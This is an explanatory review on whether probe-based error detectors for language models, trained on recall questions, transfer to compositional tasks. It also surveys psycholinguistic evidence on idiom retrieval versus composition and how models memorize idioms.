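# Whether error detectors trained on memorized recall carry over to compositional reasoning

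## How an internal error detector is built and tested

A large language model writes text piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. Its wrong answers tend to read like its right ones. An *error detector* is any procedure that scores how likely a model's answer is to be wrong, before or after the model gives it. Some error detectors use the finished text. Others use the numbers the model computes while producing the text, usually with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to separate right answers from wrong ones using only those numbers.

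Researchers have mostly trained and tested probes on questions that a model can answer from memory. "What is the capital of Colombia?" is a *recall task* because the model only needs one stored association, from Colombia to Bogotá. "What is the capital of the country where Gabriel García Márquez was born?" has the same answer but is a *compositional task*, because the model has to combine two facts and the question doesn't mention Colombia, which links them. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) contains many prompts like this, such as one about the capital of the country led by president Ali Bongo Ondimba, where the model has to identify Gabon before it can reach Libreville. Sums with several operations are also compositional, as are phrases whose meaning depends on how the words combine. However, a model that has often seen García Márquez and Bogotá together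 may have stored that link directly, in which case the longer question is also a recall task. It is not obvious whether a probe trained on recall tasks is useful on compositional ones.

### Activations, layers and tokens

A model first splits its text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens then pass through a stack of *layers*, and at each layer the model computes a list of numbers for every token, called an *activation* or hidden state. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so a question of twenty tokens produces 640 activations. Researchers usually use those of the last token, because information flows only from earlier tokens to later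 ones, so only the last token's activations can contain information from the whole text. Reading activations requires access to the model's internals, so almost all of this research uses open models.

### Building a probe

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used about the simplest recipe there is, on six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They took questions from TriviaQA, a large public collection of trivia, and fed each one to the model. At the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, they saved the activation. Then they let the model answer and marked the answer right or wrong against the reference. That leaves two piles of activations. The probe is the line from the average of the wrong pile to the average of the right pile:

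$$w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}$$

This is the *difference of means*, and $w$ is a *correctness direction*: a line in activation space along which questions the model gets right separate from questions it gets wrong. To score a new question, take its activation $h$, subtract the midpoint $\mu$ between the two averages, and measure how far the result lies along $w$:

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}, \qquad \mu = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu_{\text{right}} + \mu_{\text{wrong}}\right)$$

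Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands, with averages of (4, 3) for the right pile and (1, −1) for the wrong one. Then $w$ is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 1). A new question with activation (4.5, 2) differs from the midpoint by (2, 1). Its score is (2×3 + 1×4)/5 = 2, which puts it on the "right" side.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues needed little computing power or data to train their error detector. Fitting the linear detector took under three minutes on an ordinary processor, and 2,560 questions worked as well as the full 48,540. They set aside 10,000 questions to find the layer in each model that best separated the questions it answered correctly from those it got wrong. This layer was usually between the middle and the end of the model.

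A probe trained with refusals labeled as wrong answers may owe part of its performance to detecting refusals, which anyone can do by reading the output. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted "I don't know" as wrong, and those questions got strongly negative probe scores. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, excluded refusals because they are so easy to classify.

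The main alternative to difference of means is *logistic regression*. It turns a weighted sum of the activation's numbers into a probability of being right, $p = \sigma(w\cdot h + b)$ with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the probabilities fit the marked examples. Like difference of means, it produces a single direction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains that difference of means ignores the spread within each pile, so two piles with well-separated averages can still overlap badly if both are spread out along the same line. Logistic regression can tilt its direction away from that spread.

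### Ranking and the alarm threshold

Nearly all results in this field are reported as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a detector scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.0. If a detector gives four right answers the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and four wrong answers 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, there are 16 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 13 of them (four each for 0.9 and 0.8, three for 0.6, and two for 0.4), so the AUROC is 13/16, or about 0.81.

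The choice between the two kinds of line sometimes matters a lot on this scale. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, got 0.834 from difference of means and 0.952 from logistic regression, averaged over three models of roughly 7 billion parameters and three datasets. Detection fell to 0.499 when they deleted the difference-of-means direction from the activations, so that direction is essential even if it is not the whole signal. However, because logistic regression is free to tilt the line, it can also fit accidents of the training set. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on medical exam questions in four writing styles. The averages were nearly equal, 0.724 for difference of means and 0.721 for logistic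 regression, and difference of means did better on clinical shorthand, the style where the probes' performance dropped most.

A detector in use needs a threshold, a score below which it flags an answer as wrong, but AUROC is calculated without one. With a threshold of 0.55, the detector in the example flags three of the four wrong answers and one right one. If every score were half as large on a new task, the order would be the same and AUROC would still be 0.81, but the highest score would be 0.45, so the detector would flag every answer.

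Mishra and colleagues trained a probe on textbook-style questions and found that its best threshold varied widely with writing style. For Llama-3-8B, it was 0.64 on textbook prose, 0.97 on patients' language, 1.00 on clinical notes and 0.04 on internet slang, while AUROC fell only from 0.81 to between 0.68 and 0.73. A few labeled examples can be enough to correct the threshold. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about video, reports that resetting the threshold on eight labeled examples closed 93% of the gap to the best possible threshold wherever the mix of labels had changed. However, even the best possible threshold there barely beat always giving the more common label. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that thresholds for scoring the factuality of long answers carried over between datasets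 with little loss.

A detector with a respectable AUROC can also be of limited use, because the share of its alarms that are correct depends on how often the model is wrong. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.69 that, at one threshold, flags 57% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones. Three quarters of the answers on that test were wrong, so 85% of the flagged answers were wrong. If only a quarter of the answers had been wrong, that share would have dropped to about 39%.

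AUROC can also fall below 0.5, which means the ranking has flipped. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities and tested them on negated ones ("The city of Boston is not in Australia"). In some early layers, AUROC was near zero because the probe scored true statements as false and false ones as true. In their transfer experiments, Orgad and colleagues use the larger of AUROC and 1 minus AUROC, so 0.2 becomes 0.8. This is fair for testing whether the activations carry any signal, but someone running the detector on an unfamiliar task without labeled answers would not know to flip its scores.

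### Three different targets

A probe learns whatever distinction its labels draw, and research on "truthfulness" or "hallucination" uses at least three.

Poulis and colleagues gave their models ready-made sentences, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and trained probes to separate true from false. Such a probe finds a *truth direction*, which it uses to predict whether a statement the model reads is true. The model has not answered anything, and the label is the same whichever model reads the statement. The medical experiments of Mishra and colleagues are of the same kind, since the models judged answers that exam writers had supplied. Lee and colleagues also took their activations from prepared text, in this case pairs of factual and hallucinated text, although "hallucination" suggests a model's own mistakes.

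Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tried to predict whether a model's upcoming answer would be correct. The label here depends on the model, because one model may correctly answer a question that another gets wrong. Orgad and colleagues also used models' own answers, and compared activations from before, during and after the model wrote each answer. For Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA, their probe scored 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.71 at the last token of the response and 0.85 at the token containing the answer ("Hartford", in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut).

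For long chains of reasoning, the natural target is whether the step the model has just written is correct. This requires a label for every step, and those labels can disagree with whether the final answer is correct, because two errors may cancel out or a correct step may belong to a solution that goes wrong later. A detector applied partway through a solution does not necessarily detect bad steps. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), for example, includes a test on mathematics problems that scores a solution after 128 tokens, but for its overall correctness.

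Evidence about one of these targets is at best weak evidence about the others. For example, a model may separate "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Spain" perfectly well even if its activations don't predict its next mistake in a calculation.

### Signals that need no activations

Some alternatives to probes require fewer resources. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) lists token probabilities, agreement across several outputs and self-evaluation alongside internal states.

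A model computes a probability for every token it writes, so the average or lowest probability over an answer can serve as a confidence score with almost no extra computation. However, the score can be low just because the same answer can be worded in several ways. For example, a model may split its probability between "Bogotá" and "It is Bogotá" even when it assigns almost no probability to any other city.

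Checking whether several sampled answers to the same question agree gets around the wording problem. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes one version, *semantic entropy*, which puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, then measures how widely the answers scatter over the groups. Sampling several answers multiplies the computation needed for every question, and the method cannot detect an error the model makes every time. Orgad and colleagues found such errors when they sampled thirty answers per TriviaQA question. For some questions, the model never produced the right answer and mostly repeated the same wrong one.

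Another method is to ask the model to state its confidence, which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did by requesting a percentage. The percentages from Llama 3.1 8B were useless on TriviaQA (0.502, against 0.804 for the probe), but those from Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.913 on simple arithmetic and outperformed the trivia-trained probe. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that rewording the request does not reliably fix overconfidence. A hybrid method is to ask the model whether a given answer is correct and use the probability of "yes" as the score. In the medical experiments of Mishra and colleagues, this method tied with the probe on Llama-3-8B and came within 0.01 of it on Qwen2.5-7B.

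A probe's AUROC means little unless it is compared with a *surface baseline*, a predictor that uses only the visible text or the output probabilities. If the baseline does as well as the probe, using the activations has not improved error detection.

### Transfer tests

In a *transfer test*, researchers train a detector on one dataset, freeze it, and apply it to another. They often do this for every pair of datasets in a collection and show the results in a grid. Orgad and colleagues did this with ten datasets and four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Most scores were above 0.5, but little of this apparent transfer remained after they subtracted the score of the best baseline that used output probabilities. They concluded that truthfulness signals are "skill-specific".

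A probe's score on a single dataset can mislead because right answers differ from wrong ones in many other ways. They may be shorter, for example, or concern more famous people. On TriviaQA, a classifier that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained only on the text of the question, without access to the model, scored 0.852 for Llama 3.1 8B, better than the probe's 0.804. In the medical benchmark, correct answers tended to be longer than wrong ones after rewriting, and word count alone scored between 0.60 and 0.77. When Mishra and colleagues used the original exam options, where word count barely predicts correctness, the probe's average fell from 0.775 to 0.653. The probe therefore detects a signal beyond length, but 0.775 probably overstated its strength.

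Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to stop probes from relying on cues such as answer length and style, using three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. They added the word "True" or "False" after each of the model's answers and trained the probe to detect whether that word was correct. Each kind of answer appeared equally often with the correct and the incorrect word, so length or style alone could not predict the label. On TriviaQA, the only training set, ordinary probes scored higher for two of the three models. On two other question sets, the controlled probes scored higher in five of six comparisons. For Gemma-2-2b-it on one of those sets, HaluEval, they scored 0.745 against 0.654 for the ordinary probes. The two kinds of probe also took their activations from different tokens, so the labels may not explain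 the whole difference. Still, for the two models where ordinary probes scored higher on TriviaQA, choosing a probe by that score would have meant choosing the worse one for most of the other comparisons.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a starker case. Probes on a Llama model kept 81% of their accuracy margin over always guessing the more common label when they were tested on a new dataset. Probes on a Gemma model had the largest margin on their original dataset but did worse than that constant guess on new data. Because accuracy depends on a threshold, some of the Gemma drop could come from a misplaced threshold, with the probes still ranking examples partly correctly.

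A detector's failure to transfer should be examined as carefully as its success. Mishra and colleagues changed one thing at a time and found that a new medical specialty lowered AUROC by 0.03, a new writing style by about 0.10, and a new exam collection by 0.12 or 0.21, depending on the collection. None of these changes was designed to add a reasoning step. A drop of 0.2 between a trivia set and a set of multi-step problems is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that the extra steps caused it. Poulis and colleagues designed their factual statements with this in mind. All the statements are about which country a city is in, but they vary in how many such facts they involve and how they combine them, from a single city up to two simultaneous counts over a list of six.

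## Whether people retrieve idioms or compose them

Psychologists of language have long argued over whether people retrieve idioms from memory or work them out from the words. An idiom is a conventional phrase whose meaning differs from the one its words would normally give it. Someone who knows *kick* and *bucket* but has never met the idiom can't work out that "Jim kicked the bucket" means Jim died, so anyone who understands the sentence must have stored something about the phrase. But the phrase also has ordinary grammar, and *kick* takes its usual past tense. The dispute matters for distinguishing recall tasks from compositional tasks because understanding an idiom could count as either.

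### Four properties that vary between idioms

*Familiarity* is how well speakers know an idiom, which researchers usually measure with speakers' ratings. *Predictability* is how often people supply the idiom's last word when an experimenter leaves it out. In *The multidetermined nature of idiom processing*, Libben and Titone (2008) define *decomposability* as the extent to which the separate words contribute to the figurative meaning. *Literal plausibility* is how easily someone could mean the phrase literally.

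*Idiom Processing in Non-Native Languages* (Feldman, 2024) compares "kick the bucket" with "spill the beans". The two are about equally familiar and both make sense literally, but only "spill the beans" is decomposable, since spilling corresponds to telling and the beans to the secret. "Pop the question" is also decomposable (the question is a marriage proposal), but it has no sensible literal meaning. Idioms can also differ in predictability. "Hit the road" is very familiar, but "hit the" could just as well continue with *sack* or *ball*, whereas "by the skin of his" has practically one ending.

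In practice, the properties are hard to separate. Libben and Titone mention earlier ratings in which familiar idioms also tended to be predictable, so an experiment comparing familiar with unfamiliar idioms may also be comparing predictable with unpredictable ones. People also disagree considerably when they rate decomposability, as Milburn, Vulchanova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Native speakers kick buckets, but learners kick doors*.

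### Idioms as long words

The simplest theory is that people store an idiom in their mental dictionary like one long word. *The access and processing of idiomatic expressions* (Swinney and Cutler, 1979) called this the lexical representation hypothesis. On this hypothesis, a listener starts looking up the idiom and working out the literal meaning at the same time, on hearing the first word, and the lookup finishes first. People should therefore process idioms faster than similar phrases that they have to compose.

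Swinney and Cutler timed how long people took to decide whether strings of words were acceptable English phrases. People were faster with idioms, such as "break the ice", than with matched phrases, such as "break the cup" (an example from Conklin and Schmitt's 2012 review, *The Processing of Formulaic Language*). This held for different kinds of idioms, whether or not participants knew the materials contained any. But people can accept "break the ice" as good English before they understand it, so the result is better evidence that they store the phrase's form than that they retrieve its meaning whole.

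Gibbs (1980), in *Spilling the beans on understanding and memory for idioms in conversation*, tested understanding more directly. He proposed that people can go straight to an idiom's figurative meaning. In the serial model he argued against, a listener first works out the literal meaning, compares it with the context, and looks for another meaning only if the literal one doesn't fit. *Context and Literality in Idiom Processing* points out that, among the early theories, only Gibbs's *direct access* view implied that people need not compose the literal meaning at all.

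In his experiment, students read short stories one line at a time. The last line was a sentence such as "He's singing a different tune", which meant in one story that a politician had changed his mind and in another that a singer was performing a different song. The students then judged whether a paraphrase of it was correct. They took 1,808 milliseconds on average after idiomatic uses and 2,504 after literal ones. The serial model predicts the reverse. Without the story, they wrongly rejected the literal paraphrase 51% of the time, compared with 15% for the idiomatic one.

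Gibbs suspected that people reading a literal use of an idiom consider the idiomatic meaning before they settle on the literal one, and that this extra work should make the sentence easier to remember. In a second experiment, students listened to the stories and wrote down the last lines a day later. They correctly recalled 61% of the literal uses and 43% of the idiomatic ones. They recalled plain paraphrases of the same sentences about equally well (40% for the literal meaning and 39% for the idiomatic), so the literal stories were not simply more memorable.

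These results are strong evidence that the literal meaning doesn't have to come first. They are weaker evidence that readers skip it, because a reader could compose part of the literal meaning while working out the figurative one and still be fast. People also rarely use stock phrases literally, and readers might be slow to understand an unusual sentence whichever theory is right.

### Recognizing an idiom partway through

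A listener who has heard only "break" can't know that an idiom is coming. In *The comprehension of idioms*, Cacciari and Tabossi (1988) therefore proposed the *configuration hypothesis*, which holds that listeners process the words literally until they have heard enough to recognize a known idiom, and only then retrieve its meaning. The point of recognition is called the idiom's *key*. The hypothesis predicts that the figurative meaning becomes available earlier in a predictable idiom than in an unpredictable one.

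Cacciari and Tabossi tested this with *cross-modal priming*. Participants listen to a sentence, and at a chosen moment a string of letters appears on a screen. They decide as fast as they can whether the string is a word. They respond faster when the word is related to a meaning they already have in mind, so the response times indicate which meanings are active at that moment.

When the idiom was predictable, participants responded faster to words related to its figurative meaning than to words related to its literal meaning. When they could not recognize the idiom until its last word, they responded faster to words related to that word's literal meaning. Sprenger, Levelt and Kempen (2006), in *Lexical access during the production of idiomatic phrases*, summarize that without a helpful context, the literal meaning became active about 300 milliseconds before the figurative one, but with an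 idiomatic context, both were available immediately. These results are hard to reconcile with the long-word theory, in which the lookup starts at the first word and finishes before the literal analysis.

Sprenger and colleagues complain that researchers can't use the definition of the key to find it in an arbitrary idiom. According to Canal, Pesciarelli and colleagues, in *Basic composition and enriched integration in idiom processing*, researchers now usually place it at the word after which people can reliably guess the rest. This makes the key measurable but also makes the theory largely a claim about predictability.

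Later priming experiments, which presented target words at several delays, suggest that the switch from literal to figurative meaning is less abrupt than the idea of a key implies. The figurative meaning became steadily more active as the idiom unfolded and for up to a second after it ended. Before the end of the phrase, a plausible literal meaning interfered with the figurative one. At the end, familiarity helped. A second later, decomposability interfered, which surprised the researchers because parts that contribute to the figurative meaning ought to make it easier to reach. One possible explanation is that people were still analyzing the parts, and this analysis competed with a meaning they had already retrieved.

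### Whether the parts help

The decomposition view gives the individual words a larger role. People can often change a word in an idiom and keep its meaning. Gibbs, Nayak and colleagues (1989), in *Speakers' assumptions about the lexical flexibility of idioms*, observed that "John fastened his lips" still conveys that John kept quiet, as "buttoned his lips" does, while "kicked the pail" no longer means "died". If people stored every idiom as a fixed string, they shouldn't be able to understand "fastened his lips" either. On the decomposition view, they can because *button* and *lips* each contribute something to the figurative meaning.

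Even the verb in *kick the bucket* may contribute to the idiom's meaning. Hamblin and Gibbs (1999), in *Why You Can't Kick the Bucket as You Slowly Die*, argue that *kick* suggests suddenness, so the phrase suits a quick death better than a lingering one. Judgments like these show that people can relate the words to the idiom's meaning when they think about it, but a person might retrieve the meaning first and notice the relation afterwards.

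Conklin and Schmitt explain that, on the decomposition view, people should also understand "pop the question" faster than "ask the question", because the idiom's parts help, and should understand "kick the bucket" no faster than "fill the bucket". But in an experiment they describe, Tabossi, Fanari and Wolf (2009) found that native speakers making judgments about meaning were faster with both decomposable and nondecomposable idioms than with matched literal phrases.

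Libben and Titone collected ratings of 219 idioms and related them to performance on several comprehension tasks. In every experiment, people understood more familiar idioms better. Decomposability helped only when the task required an explicit judgment about meaning, which suggests that people use an idiom's parts mainly at a late stage, when they reflect on or check an interpretation. In a review of the field, however, Milburn and colleagues say that people typically process decomposable idioms faster than nondecomposable ones.

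### Retrieval and composition together

In *hybrid* theories, people can both retrieve an idiom and compose it. Titone and Connine (1999), in *On the compositional and noncompositional nature of idiomatic expressions*, proposed that people retrieve an idiom's meaning and analyze its words at the same time, and supported this with an eye-tracking experiment. The configuration hypothesis also includes both processes, but in that account the listener stops composing after recognizing the idiom. The hybrid theory predicts that people rely on direct retrieval when an idiom is very familiar, and that decomposability matters more when it is not.

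The most detailed evidence for a hybrid comes from speech production. Cutting and Bock (1997), whose work Sprenger and colleagues review, showed speakers two phrases and had them quickly say one, which sometimes produced blends. For example, someone might combine "meet your maker" and "kick the bucket" into "meet the bucket maker". Idioms blended more often when they had the same grammatical structure, and the misplaced words tended to replace words of the same grammatical class. Speakers therefore seem to have access to an idiom's internal grammar. But errors might arise differently from normal speech, so Sprenger and colleagues measured how quickly people produce idioms correctly.

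In the first experiment, sixteen Dutch students memorized phrases paired with prompts, usually names. Some were idioms, such as *viel buiten de boot* (literally "fell outside the boat", meaning "was excluded"), and others were literal phrases with the same noun, such as *ging met de boot* ("took the boat"). When a prompt appeared on a screen, the student had to say its phrase as fast as possible. At the same moment, the student heard either the noun from the phrase or an unrelated word.

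If speakers stored idioms as units without separate words, hearing *boot* should not help them say the idiom. If they built idioms like any other phrase, it should help equally with idioms and literal phrases. On the hybrid theory, it should help more with idioms, because *boot* activates the stored idiom, which in turn activates the other words. The results fit the hybrid theory:

| Phrase | Unrelated word | Noun from the phrase | Gain |
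|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 890 ms | 833 ms | 57 ms |
| Idiomatic | 922 ms | 807 ms | 115 ms |

The students had rehearsed the literal phrases until they were fluent, so memorization during the session is unlikely to explain the larger gain for idioms. The main limitation is that the experiment used only sixteen idioms, all with the same grammatical structure.

The second experiment tested whether the words inside an idiom keep their own meanings. Students saw the beginning of an idiom, such as *Jan viel door de …* ("Jan fell through the …"), and supplied the last word, *mand* ("basket"). The idiom means that Jan was exposed or failed, but hearing *korf*, another Dutch word for a basket, still made it easier for students to respond. When they heard a related word at the moment the phrase appeared, they made errors on 4.7% of trials, compared with 8.3% for unrelated words. In the third experiment,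 preparing to say the last word of an idiom made it easier to name words related to that word in meaning. Speakers thus appear to use the ordinary word *mand* in the idiom, with its literal meaning active, even though they also have a stored entry for the whole phrase.

Comprehension may not work the same way as production, because speakers already know what they want to say and listeners have to find out. Sprenger and colleagues urge caution about generalizing in the other direction, from comprehension to production.

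### Evidence from brain responses

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records electrical activity at the scalp with millisecond precision, so researchers can look for composition while a person is still reading the idiom. Canal and colleagues recorded people reading idioms that also make literal sense, such as "break the ice", in contexts that made either the literal or the idiomatic use highly predictable. Activity in the middle gamma band, a range of fast brain rhythms, increased only in the literal contexts. They interpreted this as a sign that readers were combining the words' literal meanings, and concluded that readers stop doing so once they have recognized an idiom.

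In *Predictability and decomposability separately contribute to compositional processing of idiomatic language*, Hubbard, Bulkes and Lai (2023) compared idioms such as "break the ice" with literal phrases that ended in the same word, such as "slip on the ice", giving readers little context before the phrase. They sometimes inserted an adjective, as in "break the freezing ice". They measured the N400, a brain response about 400 milliseconds after a word that is usually larger when the word is unexpected. The N400 varied with the predictability of the last word in both idioms and literal phrases, but inserting an adjective affected it only in idioms. They concluded that readers may still engage in composition when an idiom comes with little prior context.

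The difference in context could reconcile the two conclusions, because readers who expect an idiom have less reason to work through its words. But the gamma results are hard to interpret. Hubbard and colleagues found more gamma activity for more predictable idioms and for less decomposable ones, the opposite of what one would expect if gamma activity simply tracked composition. They suggest that gamma activity may reflect prediction or figurative processing, depending on when and where it occurs. Canal and colleagues' finding is therefore only moderate evidence that composition stops.

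"Composition" may also be too broad a term. Peterson, Burgess, Dell and Eberhard (2001) found that an idiom's grammatical structure influences the grammar of what people say next, even when the idiom allows little grammatical variation. Canal and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that people may not fully analyze an idiom's literal meaning. A person could therefore parse the grammar of "kick the bucket" without composing its literal meaning of a foot striking a pail.

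### How much speed reveals about storage

The claim that people retrieve idioms more than they compute them rests largely on evidence that native speakers process idioms faster than comparable phrases, both in ordinary reading and in laboratory judgments. Conklin and Schmitt review an eye-tracking study by Siyanova-Chanturia, Conklin and Schmitt (2011), which found that native readers spent less time on idioms such as "left a bad taste in my mouth" than on matched phrases such as "the bad taste left in his mouth". Together with the results of Tabossi and colleagues, this is good evidence that native speakers benefit from having met the whole phrase before, whether or not it is decomposable.

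However, people are also faster with frequent phrases that are entirely compositional. Arnon and Snider (2010) compared four-word phrases such as "don't have to worry", controlling for the frequency of the individual words, and found that people processed the more frequent phrases faster. People may store those phrases too, but they may just be better at anticipating the next word. *The Idiom Processing Advantage is Explained By Surprisal* attributes the advantage for idioms to surprisal, which measures how improbable a word is given the words before it:

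$$\text{surprisal}(w) = -\log p(w \mid \text{preceding words})$$

On this explanation, people read *ice* quickly after "break the" because they expect it, and they would read an equally expected word in a literal phrase just as quickly. Reading speed alone would then be poor evidence that they retrieved the idiom's meaning whole.

One experiment found no advantage for idioms when they were as familiar and predictable as literal sentences. In *The role of left and right hemispheres*, Proverbio, Crotti and colleagues (2009) had fifteen volunteers read 360 Italian sentences, some idiomatic and some literal, and decide whether each was related to a word that followed. The volunteers responded faster after the literal sentences, although the researchers thought this probably reflected a difference in task difficulty. In Sprenger and colleagues' production experiment, students also produced idioms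 slightly more slowly than literal phrases when they heard an unrelated word, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### People reading in a second language

Second-language speakers are another useful test because they may know an idiom's words well but have usually met the idiom itself less often. In the eye-tracking study by Siyanova-Chanturia and colleagues, nonnative readers were no faster with idioms than with matched phrases, and they seemed to read figurative uses more slowly than literal ones. Cieślicka (2006) had nonnative speakers listen to sentences containing idioms such as "bury the hatchet" and then decide whether a string of letters was a word. They responded faster to *axe*, which relates to the literal meaning, than to *forgive*. Conklin and Schmitt caution that *hatchet* would bring *axe* to mind in almost any sentence, so this result may exaggerate how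 literally the listeners took the idiom.

In an experiment that Milburn and colleagues describe, Senaldi and Titone tried to disrupt retrieval by having French–English bilinguals read English idioms whose last word was in French, such as "Dolan spilled the *fèves*" (beans). If readers depended on recognizing the fixed phrase, the switch should have slowed them more than in an ordinary phrase like "Dolan cooked the *fèves*". It didn't, which suggests that they were composing both. Finding no difference is weaker evidence than finding one, but the result agrees with the new experiment by Milburn and colleagues. They tracked the eye movements of native and advanced second-language listeners, who heard sentences with the last word missing while looking at pictures of possible endings. The results suggested that the second-language listeners took a more compositional approach.

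The difference between native speakers and learners is one of degree. An earlier reading experiment by Conklin and Schmitt found that proficient nonnative readers also read idioms and other set phrases faster than matched phrases. Beck and Weber (2016) tested proficient German learners of English and emphasized their similarity to native speakers in *Bilingual and Monolingual Idiom Processing Is Cut from the Same Cloth*. Wolter and Yamashita, whose work Milburn and colleagues also review, found that the frequency of a whole phrase influenced native speakers and more proficient learners more strongly, while the frequency of its individual words influenced learners more than native speakers. Experience with a phrase therefore seems to move people gradually from composing it toward retrieving it.

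### Why a sharp divide is unlikely

*The wrong horse was bet on* cites recent evidence that an idiom's literal meaning stays active throughout the sentence, which suggests that people don't simply switch from composing to retrieving once they recognize the idiom. Recognition evidently doesn't require an intact phrase either, since the figurative meaning can appear even where the grammar rules it out. The same paper describes an eye-tracking experiment in which readers activated the idiom "kick the bucket" when *kicked* ended one sentence and *the bucket* began the next, in a story about a ball and some orange slices.

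The case for retrieval is weakest for unfamiliar idioms and second-language readers, and strongest for familiar idioms that native speakers meet in a helpful context. Even then, people seem to process at least some of the individual words and grammar. This evidence best fits the hybrid account, in which people can retrieve and compose the same string at the same time, and the balance between the two varies from one idiom to another.

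## Retrieval and computation inside language models

Most common idioms appear many times in a language model's training text, so the model could store them whole or work them out from their words. Psychologists have to use response times and brain activity to infer which a human reader does. With an open model, researchers can inspect every layer and switch off parts of it.

### Idioms completed from memory

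Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, looked for internal signs of retrieval while models supplied the last word of an idiom. To find idioms that a model could complete only from memory, they required the last word to be the only correct continuation in any context and to depend on the entire phrase before it. "Crying over spilt" qualifies because someone who didn't know the idiom might expect *wine* or *juice* instead of *milk*. "It's raining cats and" doesn't qualify because *cats* by itself suggests *dogs*.

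Haviv and colleagues dropped idioms of fewer than four words, idioms whose last word at least three of four language models could guess from a fragment, and idioms whose last word was too similar in meaning to an earlier word. That left 814 idioms, fewer than half of those they had collected. They then tested two sizes each of GPT-2 and BERT, early language models with under a billion parameters. The models completed between 28% and 48% of the idioms correctly, and the researchers counted the correctly completed idioms as memorized.

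At its last layer, a model converts its activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Haviv and colleagues applied the same conversion at every earlier layer:

$$p^{\ell} = \text{softmax}(E h^{\ell})$$

Here $h^{\ell}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, $E$ contains one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. This let them track the probability of the word the model eventually chose and its rank among all tokens.

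For memorized idioms, the chosen word rose in two distinct phases. In the lower layers, its rank climbed from the thousands to near the top while its probability stayed close to zero. Its probability then rose abruptly, ending above 0.6 in every model. When the models got an idiom wrong or continued a snippet of Wikipedia, the phases were much less distinct and the final probability was about 0.2.

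Haviv and colleagues also disabled parts of GPT-2 Medium's *feed-forward sublayers*, the part of each layer that processes one token at a time. Doing this in the first few layers changed many answers, but doing it in the upper layers changed very few. This suggests that the early layers retrieve the word and the later ones make the model more confident in it. However, they tested only memorized idioms, and disabling parts of the earliest layers might disrupt other predictions just as much.

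The two phases also appeared when GPT-2 Medium correctly completed facts, such as "The native language of Jean Marais is French", which it did for only 786 of 17,855 statements. Unlike with idioms, the probability of the chosen word fell from 0.62 to 0.21 in the last two layers, probably because most factual statements can continue in several ways. Haviv and colleagues checked 100 of them by hand, and for 82 the model's top five predictions included more than one correct continuation.

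Linear classifiers trained on the ranks and probabilities across layers separated memorized from other predictions with 77% to 85% accuracy, and did better than classifiers that used only the model's output. Because "memorized" here means "completed correctly", such a classifier, when applied to idioms, is in effect an error detector for a recall task. But it could be responding to retrieval, to correctness or just to confidence. Distinguishing these would require answers that the model computes and to which it assigns equally high probability. If the answer to an easy sum also rose in two phases, the phases would be a sign of confidence rather than of memory.

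### Memorized and unmemorized idioms in six languages

A model that can supply *milk* may still be unable to identify the idiom's meaning. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization or Reasoning?*, tested both abilities using a collection of 64,660 idioms in English, German, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Turkish. They asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-32B and Aya-Expanse-32B to choose each idiom's meaning from five options, and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right meaning in all three orderings. Like Haviv and colleagues, they treated an idiom as memorized if the model could supply its last word.

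Every model understood memorized idioms better in every language. The difference ranged from 3.8 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3 in Chinese to 15.8 for Qwen2.5-32B in English. For GPT-4o, it was largest in Turkish, at 13.5 points:

| Language | Idioms GPT-4o had memorized | Accuracy on memorized idioms | Accuracy on unmemorized idioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 67.2% | 96.4% | 90.4% |
| German | 49.5% | 92.2% | 85.6% |
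| Chinese | 70.3% | 93.4% | 80.0% |
| Korean | 26.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% |
| Arabic | 27.3% | 81.0% | 73.9% |
| Turkish | 35.1% | 85.9% | 72.4% |

GPT-4o did well even on idioms it couldn't complete. Random guessing would pass all three orderings less than 1% of the time. Kim and colleagues conclude that models combine memory with composition and context, which resembles the hybrid account of how people understand idioms.

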